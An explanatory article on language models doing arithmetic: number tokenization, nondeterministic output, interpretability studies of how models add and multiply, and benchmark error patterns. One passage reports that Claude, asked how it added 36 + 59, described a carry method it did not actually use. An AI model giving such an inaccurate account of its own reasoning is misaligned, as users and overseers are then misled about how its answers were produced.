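# Should language models be used for calculation, and why do people treat them as computers or as colleagues?

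## What happens when someone asks a language model for a number?

A language model, or LLM, is a program trained to continue text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask them questions in ordinary language, and many of those questions call for a figure, such as the total of a column of expenses or the tax due on a salary. The model replies in a sentence, as it does to any other question, and the figure it gives may be right or wrong. A pocket calculator would reach its figure by a very different process.

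Calculating a figure, recalling one and proving a theorem are different jobs, though people call all of them "maths". The answer to 4,638 + 5,367 follows entirely from the numbers in the question. The population of Norway in 2020 is a published figure that arithmetic alone can't produce, so the model must have absorbed it in training or find it in a document. A proof that there are infinitely many primes is a chain of reasoning that a mathematician or a proof-checking program can go through line by line. Skill at one of these jobs carries over to the others less than one would expect. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) points out that models from Google and OpenAI have won medals at international mathematics competitions, while the 2024 and 2025 models tested in the paper became less accurate at plain addition as the numbers grew longer.

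Many everyday requests require both recall and calculation. To find the tax on a salary, a model has to recall the current rates and then multiply, and a calculator helps only with the multiplication. Researchers also give models arithmetic problems, and Boykis (2024) argued in *Why are we using LLMs as calculators?* that they do so mainly to learn whether models can reason, not to replace calculators.

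### One sum, two machines

Take the question "What is 4,638 + 5,367?" The answer is 10,005.

A pocket calculator converts each key press into binary and holds the digits in memory until the user presses an operation key. In a common scheme, each digit gets four binary places, so 4,638 becomes 0100 0110 0011 1000. To add 5,367, a fixed circuit works through the columns from the right. It adds 8 and 7 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1. Each remaining column adds up to 9, and the carried 1 makes it 10, so the total is 10,005. The wiring determines every step, so only one output is possible unless the hardware fails. Boykis explains that subtraction, multiplication and division are variations on the same addition.

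A language model starts by cutting the question into tokens, the units of text that it reads and writes. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. From the text so far it computes a score for every token in that vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give it as

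p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature. In their toy example four candidate tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 the probabilities come out at about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of scores for the next position. This loop runs until the answer is complete.

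So the model may produce "10", then a comma, then "005". It writes the number from left to right, which is awkward for addition because carries move from right to left. The leading column here is 4 + 5, which makes 9 unless a carry arrives, and in this sum one does, starting from the units column. A calculator works out the units before it reaches the thousands. A model that answers at once has to account for that carry in its scores before it writes the first digit. Nothing in the loop checks afterwards that the sum is correct.

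### How a number becomes tokens

Model developers split numbers into tokens in different ways. Some models give every digit its own token. Others have a token for each string of one, two or three digits, and split longer numbers into groups of three, starting from the left.

| As typed | Single digits | Groups of up to three, from the left |
|---|---|---|
| 4638 | 4 · 6 · 3 · 8 | 463 · 8 |
| 4,638 | 4 · , · 6 · 3 · 8 | 4 · , · 638 |
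| 8302080 | 8 · 3 · 0 · 2 · 0 · 8 · 0 | 830 · 208 · 0 |
| 8,302,080 | 8 · , · 3 · 0 · 2 · , · 0 · 8 · 0 | 8 · , · 302 · , · 080 |

When digits are grouped from the left, the same token can stand for different values. The token "463" stands for 463 when it is the whole number, but for 4,630 when an 8 follows it, as in "4638". Commas change the grouping because people place them by counting from the right.

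The way digits were grouped once made a large difference to accuracy. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) asked OpenAI's March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to add seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight solved examples in each prompt. Adding commas to the numbers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, so the gain did not come from the familiarity of commas. Omitting commas reduced accuracy most when the total had more digits than either number being added, because the groups in the answer then no longer lined up with those in the question. GPT-3.5 got 8.25% of such sums right without commas.

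Both schemes remained in use in later models. Bie and colleagues report that GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, and they inferred from Anthropic's token counter that Claude Opus 4.1 does much the same. They found strong evidence that Gemini 2.5 uses single digits. Among models with downloadable weights, *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen as a single-digit family and newer versions of Llama as using multi-digit tokens.

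It is harder to say which scheme is better for arithmetic. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small models from scratch on three-digit sums such as 347 + 231 = 578, with the digits reversed so that the units came first. A model that writes the answer as one token must choose among a thousand possibilities in a single step, while a model that writes each digit separately makes three choices among ten. At their best, the models that used single-digit tokens throughout got every test sum right, while those that used whole-number tokens throughout averaged 85%. This result favours single digits, but Bie and colleagues found that the commercial models with single-digit tokens shifted one operand out of line more often than the others did. Those models also differ in size and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.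 Published comparisons seldom help, because only 11 of the 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning that Baeumel and colleagues surveyed mentioned how the models split numbers.

### Three routes to a figure

The simplest route is a direct answer, in which the model generates the digits of 10,005 straight after the question.

The model can also write out reasoning, for instance the four column sums with their carries, before giving the total. Each step becomes part of the text from which it computes the next token. When the model reaches the tens column, the carry from the units is already in that text.

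The remaining route is a tool call. The model generates a request, such as a line of code containing 4638 + 5367. The software around the model sends this to a calculator or code interpreter and adds the result, 10005, to the text. The model then generates its reply from that text, token by token. The addition is as dependable as a calculator's, but the model still has to make the call and copy the result. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, with code execution available, occasionally failed at each step.

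Someone who asks a language model for a sum often has little control over whether it reasons before answering. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes reasoning as optional on each request. A simple factual question might get none, while a multistep maths problem triggers it. Developers can turn the general level of reasoning up or down, but no level guarantees it every time. They can also choose whether to show the user a summary of the reasoning. In one sample response in the guide, 312 of the 348 generated tokens were reasoning, and a user could have seen none of them.

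ChatGPT offers more control, at least to paying users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page current in December 2026, lists thinking levels from Instant through Medium and High to Extra High, with a separate Pro option. The available choices depend on the subscription, and ChatGPT may switch to another model once a user reaches a limit. On the Plus and Pro plans, typing "think harder" does not move a request from Instant to a higher level, according to OpenAI. Business customers have a setting that lets ChatGPT add thinking to Instant automatically. These options also change quickly. In November 2025, OpenAI said an "Auto" option would send each query to the most suitable model, as Willison quoted in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*. Two people who type the same sum into ChatGPT may therefore get figures from different models, produced in different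 ways, and the replies may not show this.

### Being right and being repeatable

Accuracy is how often an answer is correct. Reproducibility is whether the same question gets the same answer again, right or wrong.

Suppose an office lists ten invoices in a spreadsheet, but the formula for the total covers only nine of them. The spreadsheet returns the same wrong total every time, so its result is reproducible but inaccurate. Now suppose someone gives the ten amounts to a language model a hundred times and gets the correct total 96 times and four different wrong totals. Someone who asks only once is more likely to get the right total from the model. However, a person who finds the spreadsheet's mistake can correct the formula for good, while checking one of the model's answers doesn't show whether the next will be correct.

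### Why the same question can get different answers

The most direct cause is random sampling. Once the probabilities are computed, the software can either take the most probable token each time, called greedy decoding, or draw a token at random according to the probabilities. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, the most probable token has a 64% chance, so a random draw picks a different token more than a third of the time. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities and makes such draws more frequent. At T = 2 the most probable token's chance falls to 45%, and at T = 0.5 it rises to 87%. In most software, a temperature of zero means greedy decoding. One early draw can also change the rest of the answer, since every later token depends on it.

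Even with sampling switched off, a model often gives different answers to the same question, partly because of rounding. Computers store most of the numbers inside a model with a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A model calculates its scores for the next token with a great many additions, and doing them in a different order shifts the scores slightly.

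Such a shift matters only when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two answers diverged at that word. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size. For a small reasoning model at a common low-precision setting, the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the 12 combinations, or roughly three of the 30 problems, even though the model and the questions were the same. Higher numerical precision removed almost all of the variation.

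Thinking Machines Lab showed that the order of addition changes on a single machine mainly because servers process several users' requests together in batches. The size of a batch depends on traffic, and the software divides up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. One person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also gave, is that a graphics processor does many additions in parallel and they finish in an unpredictable order. But when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor, it got exactly the same result each time.

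To measure the effect, the company ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero on a large Qwen model and got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true. After engineers replaced the batch-sensitive parts of the software, all thousand answers matched. An easy sum is probably safe from this kind of variation, because the model should give the correct digits a much higher probability than any others. A long calculation with pages of written-out reasoning has many more points where two tokens could be almost equally likely.

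Servers also save time by reusing work on text they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) traces differences in answers to that reuse even when each request runs alone, so batching is not the only cause.

Operators can make a model's output repeatable, but the model then runs more slowly. *LLM-42* (January 2026) described deterministic operation as used mostly for debugging and verification, and measured a 56% drop in throughput when a single request in a batch required it. The slowdown has since shrunk. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) reported that existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, while its own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long.

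Such repairs don't change the material that the software feeds to the model. Hydari and Iqbal list retrieved documents, live databases and changes of model version among the other reasons that output varies. A model that looks up an exchange rate on Monday and again on Friday may convert the same invoice to two different totals, both correct.

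## How does a language model add and multiply without a tool?

Simple arithmetic suits interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of trained models, well because they can generate thousands of questions and know every answer in advance. Their main studies of arithmetic look at direct answers, where the order of the digits is a problem.

### The first digit can depend on the last column

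Writing the leftmost digit first does little harm in most sums, even though carries move from right to left. In 147 + 293, for example, the tens digits add up to 13, so they carry 1 to the hundreds column whatever the units add up to. The first digit of the total is therefore 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

The sum 4,638 + 5,367 = 10,005 is close to the worst case. Every column except the units adds up to 9 and passes on a carry only if it receives one. If the second number were 5,361, no carry would start and the total would be 9,999, which shares no digit with 10,005. A model therefore can't safely write even the first digit until it has taken the units column into account.

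The same thing in symbols: let t_i be the sum of the digits in column i, counting the units as column 0, and let c_i be the carry that comes into that column. Then

digit_i = (t_i + c_i) mod 10

c_(i+1) = ⌊(t_i + c_i) / 10⌋

where "mod 10" keeps the last digit and the half-brackets mean rounding down. Every carry depends on the one before it. The leading 1 of 10,005 is c_4, which comes at the end of four such steps.

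Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that language models skip most of this chain and estimate each carry from the next column alone. If that column adds up to 8 or less, there is no carry, and if it adds up to 10 or more, there is one. If it adds up to 9, the rule amounts to a guess with even odds. For 4,638 + 5,367, a model following this rule would guess each of the first three digits and reach the right total one time in eight. A model could improve on that by using the digits it has already written, since a leading 1 is possible only if a carry reached the thousands column.

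Part of the evidence comes from probes, small classifiers trained to read a quantity from a model's internal state. Researchers probed Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two open models that write one digit at a time, just before each wrote the hundreds digit of a three-digit total. The probes identified the tens digit of the total fairly often, but the units digit less than 24% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. Consistent with this, both models did well on sums such as 252 + 163, where the tens column settles the carry, but often got the hundreds digit wrong in sums such as 246 + 155 or 256 + 142, where the tens add up to 9 and the carry depends on the units.

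The overall accuracy fits the rule less well than the paper suggests. Baeumel and colleagues calculated that the rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, and they measured accuracies between 94.6% and 98.0%. But they treated all 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. With random digits, a sum of 9 comes up one time in ten, which lowers the prediction to 95%. Gemma scored 97.1% without a solved example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, so it probably used something beyond the next column at least sometimes.

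Adding more numbers makes the carry harder to guess. With four operands it can be anything from 0 to 3, and 9 of the 37 possible column sums leave it uncertain. Accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as the rule predicts. Llama-3-8B, which writes up to three digits per token, had the same weakness at the boundaries between tokens. It handled sums such as 111,721 + 111,435, where the hundreds column alone produces the carry into the thousands, but did much worse on sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, where that carry starts in the tens. The paper leaves open whether larger models look further ahead.

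### Inside a single step

Llama-3 can write a three-digit total as a single token, so the order in which it writes digits doesn't matter for small sums. Several groups have used such sums to study what a model computes between reading the question and writing the answer.

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token in the text as a long list of numbers, called its internal state, and updates that state through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens into the current token's state, and simple units called neurons then transform the result. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's state to score every possible next token.

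A probe can show that that state contains a piece of information, but not whether the model uses it. To find out what affects the answer, researchers change the output of individual components. In activation patching, they run the model on "226 − 68 =", replace one component's output with its output on "21 + 17 =", and measure how far the answer shifts. They can also switch a component off.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) applied these methods to all four arithmetic operations in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads bring the operands and the operator to the equals sign, and neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the behaviour.

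Each of these neurons follows a crude rule. One becomes active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others become active when an operand is even, or when the answer leaves a certain remainder when divided by 5. Together they give 158 the highest score for 226 − 68, although no single neuron works out the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules of thumb a "bag of heuristics".

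The researchers tested the idea by sorting the neurons into types and switching off one type at a time. Accuracy on sums that fitted the type's pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other sums. In Pythia, switching off the 25 most relevant neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero. These results are good causal evidence that the neurons matter. The explanation of mistakes is weaker, because the sums that Llama3-8B got wrong had more relevant neurons than the ones it got right, and those neurons gave the correct answer only slightly less support in total. The researchers also defined the types themselves, by looking for patterns that a person would recognise.

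Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as well as Llama3.1-8B, and found a more orderly method. It can be pictured as adding 36 and 59 on a dial. On a dial with ten positions, numbers ending in 6, such as 6, 36 and 96, sit at 216 degrees, and numbers ending in 9, such as 59, sit at 324 degrees. The two angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5, so the last digit of the sum is 5. On a dial with a hundred positions, 36 sits at 129.6 degrees and 59 at 212.4 degrees. These add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

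The models' internal states for the numbers 0 to 99 fitted a combination of four such dials, with 2, 5, 10 and 100 positions, and a straight line, with larger numbers further along it. A dial with T positions represents a number a as cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T). All four dials return to the same positions every 100 numbers, so only the straight line separates 95 from 195. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the combined shape a generalised helix.

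They tested whether GPT-J uses this shape by replacing the model's real state for an operand with the nearest point on the fitted helix. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real state and 3.1 for a polynomial curve with the same number of terms. They also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two operands to the last token. Neuron blocks 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer.

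The researchers could not isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. They suspect that the network uses an identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they did not find the neurons using it. The model they examined most closely, GPT-J, got only 80.5% of the sums right. In Llama3.1-8B, which got 98%, the helix for the sum had less influence on the answer.

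### One group of neurons for each digit

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) instead examines addition one digit position at a time. The researchers looked for neurons in Llama 3 8B whose activity depends on the pair of digits in one position, then swapped those neurons' activity between two sums. The correct answers to 347 + 231 and 261 + 512 are 578 and 773. When the researchers ran the first sum but gave the neurons for the units digit their activity from the second, the model answered 573, so only the last digit changed.

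The swap did not always produce the expected number. In Llama 3 8B, it did so in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. When a swap did change the answer, it mostly changed the intended digit, and OLMo 2 7B behaved similarly. In Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time, the researchers found a large group of neurons for the digit it was about to write, a smaller one for the next digit and none for the digit after that, which is consistent with the one-column lookahead.

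These three accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even answers counts as a rule of thumb in one, a reading from a two-position dial in another and part of the units group in the third. Baeumel and colleagues looked for this overlap in some neurons from their own study, in what they present as a small, preliminary check. One neuron that favours even answers belonged to the units group, and one that favours answers from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group.

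Studies disagree about how many neurons are involved and whether the process is an algorithm. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues needed made up 1.5% of a layer, while neurons tied to particular digit positions made up about 60% of a layer in Llama 3 8B. Researchers selected the first group by its effect on the answer and the second by how sharply the neurons distinguished digit pairs, which may account for much of the gap. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the process an algorithm, though they allow that it may be one of several methods in the same network, while Nikankin and colleagues say there is no algorithm. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of model can't explain this disagreement, which seems to be largely about how to describe the same neurons. Neither team found a procedure that would work for numbers of any length, as column addition does.

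The main digit-swapping experiments also left out carrying, the hardest part of 4,638 + 5,367. When the researchers swapped in the activity for the units digit from a sum that did carry, 347 + 415, the answer to 347 + 231 tended to become 572. It seldom became 582, as it would have if the carry had transferred too. The carry must therefore come from somewhere else in the network.

### Carries as a matter of degree

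In *The Shape of Addition* (June 2026), Wen, Zhu and colleagues studied how a language model carries when it adds. They gave Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit at a time, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and examined its state in the last layer. They argue that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity, the "carry potential", and then rounds it down to a whole number.

The exact potential is the sum of the next column divided by 10, plus the sum of the column after that divided by 100, and so on, which is the same as putting a decimal point in front of each number's remaining digits and adding the results. For the first digit of 147 + 293, the potential is 0.47 + 0.93 = 1.40. This rounds down to a carry of 1, and a small error in the estimate would not change that. For the leading 1 of 4,638 + 5,367, the potential is 0.4638 + 0.5367 = 1.0005, so the carry is also 1. If the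 second number were 5,361, the potential would be 0.9999 and the carry would be 0. A model whose estimate is off by a thousandth could get either of the last two sums wrong.

Qwen3-4B's mistakes followed this pattern, and were most frequent when the potential was near a whole number and rarest when it was about halfway between two. A curve based on random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the estimate fitted the error rates fairly well (R² = 0.80). The researchers also pushed the internal state along the line between a carry of 1 and a carry of 2. States further from the boundary needed a larger push to change the digit. This is causal evidence about the last layer, but how the earlier layers arrive at the estimate remains unknown.

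The one-column rule picks out nearly the same sums. When the tens digits of two three-digit numbers add up to 9, the potential for the hundreds digit lies between 0.90 and 1.08. But that rule implies a 50% error rate for all these sums, while the noise that Wen and colleagues fitted would give an error rate of about 2% at 0.90 and 50% at 1.00. A graded estimate of this kind may be why Gemma did better than it would have by guessing.

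Wen and colleagues also tried to correct the model's answers. They trained one probe to read the column sum from the model's state and another to read the carry potential, then replaced any digit that was inconsistent with both. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a stricter version of the check, supplying the true carry gave 96.0%, whereas supplying the true column sum gave only 90.5%. So Qwen3-4B adds the digits within a column quite reliably, and most of its errors come from the carry.

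### What Claude did with 36 + 59

All the models discussed so far have downloadable weights, so outside researchers can examine their internals. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers similarly examined one of their own commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* describes their method, which replaces the model's neuron blocks with a more interpretable substitute trained to imitate them. The researchers can then trace how one component influences another, from the question to the answer.

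Researchers found that a model adding 36 and 59 used two routes in parallel. One route estimates the total, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other finds only the last digit, as if from a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that aren't arithmetic problems, such as a list of academic references. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and the model can get the year by adding the volume number to 1959. When the researchers replaced that entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which is strong evidence that the model was adding.

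They also asked Claude to explain briefly how it had got 95. It described the method people learn at school, saying that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when the researchers traced the sum again within this longer conversation, they found the same two routes as before. According to the researchers, a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through adjustments to its parameters that no text describes, so its explanation need not match its method.

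This study looked closely at a single sum, using a substitute that only approximates the real model. Still, it gives a reason to be careful with such explanations. When a model gives a total and then describes a sensible method, the description is not evidence that it used that method.

### Why multiplication is harder

In a long addition of two numbers, each column holds one pair of digits and the carry is never more than 1. In a multiplication, every digit of one number meets every digit of the other. For 4,638 × 5,367 = 24,892,146, the columns look like this:

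| Column | Products of digits | Sum | Sum with carry | Digit written | Carry passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8×7 | 56 | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| Tens | 3×7 + 8×6 | 69 | 74 | 4 | 7 |
| Hundreds | 6×7 + 3×6 + 8×3 | 84 | 91 | 1 | 9 |
| Thousands | 4×7 + 6×6 + 3×3 + 8×5 | 113 | 122 | 2 | 12 |
| Ten thousands | 4×6 + 6×3 + 3×5 | 57 | 69 | 9 | 6 |
| Hundred thousands | 4×3 + 6×5 | 42 | 48 | 8 | 4 |
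| Millions | 4×5 | 20 | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| Ten millions | none | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The 2 in the thousands place depends on ten of the sixteen products, four in its own column and six in the columns to its right. The first and last digits are easier to find. The last needs only 8 × 7, and the first follows from a rough estimate, since 4,600 × 5,400 is a little under 25 million. Neither method gives the digits in the middle.

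Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small two-layer transformer on 80,800 multiplications of four-digit numbers. They wrote the numbers backwards, units first, so that the carries ran in the same direction as the writing, but the network still got fewer than 1% of the products right. It learned the units, tens and highest digits of the product early and the hundreds digit later, but it never learned the four in between. Training for 60 passes through the data didn't help, and neither did using a twelve-layer network.

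### What a network can represent and what training finds

A transformer can learn to multiply. The same two-layer network got all 1,000 test products right when Bai and colleagues trained it differently. At first, every training example included the intermediate steps. For 12 × 34, these would be 48, 360 and the running total, 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted a few tokens from the start of the steps, until only the question and the answer were left. By then, the network was doing the steps internally.

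The researchers could see roughly how the network multiplied. Attention heads in the first layer each picked out a pair of digits, and the network stored information about their product at that point in the text. Heads in the second layer collected the stored products that a given column needed. The network represented digits in a periodic arrangement, much like the dials that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe. In another experiment, the researchers left out the written steps and instead trained the network to predict, at each digit, the column sum including its carry, and it reached 99% accuracy.

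So a network of this size can represent a method that works, but ordinary training fails to find it. Training changes the parameters in small steps that each reduce the error a little. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network settles into a partial solution that gets the easy digits right, and that no small step from there leads towards the full method. Their networks were tiny and trained only on multiplication, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a large language model. They mention earlier work in which a model with two billion parameters reached 95% accuracy after training on multiplication, which suggests that larger models are less prone to getting stuck this way.

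*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty to writing numbers in a single line, which creates the distant connections between digits. If the products of digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. This explanation of the difficulty is persuasive, but it is less help to someone using a chatbot, because a language model receives its text in a line, and a 321-parameter network built for multiplication can't do anything else. According to both papers, though, a small network can multiply.

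### What written-out steps add

When a model answers directly, it has to work out all the carries within its fixed stack of layers before it writes the first digit. Writing out the reasoning spreads this work over many tokens. If the model writes out the column sums of 4,638 + 5,367 from the right, each step needs only two digits and one carry. By the time it writes 10,005, it has already worked out the carries and can copy the digits from those steps.

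The same approach breaks 4,638 × 5,367 into rows:

- 4,638 × 7 = 32,466
- 4,638 × 60 = 278,280, running total 310,746
- 4,638 × 300 = 1,391,400, running total 1,702,146
- 4,638 × 5,000 = 23,190,000, running total 24,892,146

These are the partial products and running totals that Bai and colleagues put into their training examples, except that here the model writes them when it answers. Because these steps come before the final total, they can affect it, unlike Claude's explanation of 36 + 59, which Claude gave after the answer.

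Working in rows removes only some of the original difficulty. A model that writes 32,466 in one go has to work out four products and their carries before it writes the first digit, and each running total requires another long addition. It can split these into smaller steps, but that takes more text. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* describes written-out reasoning as only partially effective because it gives the model more successive steps but leaves the numbers in a single line. The model still has to pick out the right digits from a text that grows with every step.

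## How often are the figures wrong, and in what ways?

Bie and colleagues at Google did the most detailed study of wrong totals, testing models from 2024 and 2025. They generated 100 pairs of random numbers for every length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 sums in all, and asked each model "What is A + B? Write just the answer." This kept written steps out of the reply, though a model could still have reasoned first without showing it. They tried several other wordings, and none made the answers significantly more accurate.

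They tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, as well as a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. The marking was lenient. Software removed commas from each reply, picked out the string of digits closest to the correct total and checked whether the two matched exactly. If the total was 1234, the reply "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" counted as correct, but "1 234", with a space, counted as wrong.

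Even with this marking, every model without code execution became much less accurate as the numbers grew longer. Most made some mistakes at 20 digits, and a few sums of two or three digits went wrong too. The paper counts almost 18,000 answers with a shifted operand or a close-carry error, the two most common mistakes, which is about a quarter of all the answers collected. Half of the sums had more than 50 digits, so the rate for everyday amounts would be far lower.

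### Shifted numbers and close carries

A shifted operand is a number that is misaligned with the one it is being added to. For example, the correct answer to 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but if the first number shifts one place to the left, the sum becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as shifted if its first six digits matched those of a total that a shift of up to ten places would produce. Each sum has only 20 such totals, and there are about a million possible six-digit openings, so few answers would match by chance.

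A close carry is a column whose sum, including any incoming carry, is exactly 9 or 10. An error of one there changes whether a 1 moves to the next column. For example, a model that misses the carry in 11 + 19 gives an answer in the twenties instead of 30, and a model that carries by mistake in 10 + 19 gives an answer in the thirties instead of 29. Every column of 4,638 + 5,367 except the units is a close carry. The researchers classified each mistake only by the first wrong digit from the left, which is also the first wrong digit the model wrote.

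| Model | Mistakes that fit either pattern | Digits per token | Commonest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to three | three places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to three | three places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to three | varied |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | one | one place |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | one | one place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | one | one place |

The percentages are shares of each model's mistakes, so a high percentage doesn't mean the model was often wrong. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes involved close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's came from shifting an operand. Some of the remaining mistakes were runaway answers of up to thousands of digits.

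A shift usually makes most of the digits wrong and the total far too large, so a rough estimate would expose it. A close-carry error often changes only a digit or two, and if it happens near the right-hand end of a long total, the answer still looks reasonable.

GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it groups digits in threes from the left. It splits 123456789 into 123 · 456 · 789, the same groups that commas would mark, but it splits 12345678 into 123 · 456 · 78, and the short last token changes the place value of every group before it. Shifts in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which group digits the same way, also followed a three-digit cycle. The models with single-digit tokens showed no such cycle.

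This evidence is circumstantial, because Bie and colleagues did not change the grouping to see whether the shifts went away. Singh and Strouse changed the grouping on older models by adding commas, and accuracy rose sharply. But short tokens can't be the only cause, since the models with single-digit tokens shifted operands more often overall.

### How small risks add up

Bie and colleagues also proposed a simple formula for close-carry errors. Suppose that a model gets every ordinary column right, and that at each close carry it has the same small chance p of failing, whatever happened at the others. It gets past one close carry with probability 1 − p, past two with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and past all n of them with probability

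P(correct) = (1 − p)^n

About a fifth of columns produce a close carry, meaning a total of 9 or 10. Without an incoming carry, ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9 and nine add up to 10. With an incoming carry, nine pairs give a total of 9 and ten give 10, so the count is 19 in both cases.

If p is 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the formula gives these results:

- A sum of two 20-digit numbers has about four close carries, and the model gets it right with probability 0.99⁴, or about 96%.
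- A sum of two 75-digit numbers has about 15, and the probability falls to 0.99¹⁵, or about 86%.

So a model that handles 99 close carries out of 100 correctly would still get one 75-digit sum in seven wrong.

To test the formula, the researchers selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and set p separately for each model to match its overall error rate on them. They then looked at where the first failure occurred. If failures are independent, a model gets exactly i close carries right before the first failure with probability p(1 − p)^i. The results were often close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B.

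However, several models failed at the last close carry less often than the formula predicts, which fits their generally greater accuracy on the lowest digits. The formula also leaves out shifted operands, the main problem for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it can't explain why GPT-5 did better at every third length.

The model that Wen and colleagues studied failed more often the closer its carry potential was to a whole number. If other models resemble it, their chance of failure probably also varies from one close carry to another.

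### Products that are nearly right

Multiplication errors look different, at least in small models. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (*Close enough?*, 2026) gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications, from single digits up to three digits by four. The set included every possible pair of one- and two-digit numbers and random samples of the larger ones. Each prompt contained only the question, such as "47 × 86 =", and the models could write at most ten tokens, too few to write out any reasoning. Accuracy ranged from 25.0% for Llama-3.2-3B to 60.8% for Qwen3.5-0.8B.

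Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, and in 92.7% of those errors it replaced an even digit with another even digit or an odd digit with another odd one. Picking a wrong digit at random would do this about 44% of the time, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits match the correct one in being odd or even. For example, 47 × 86 is 4,042, and a model with this pattern of errors would be much more likely to answer 4,022 or 4,062 than 4,032 or 4,052.

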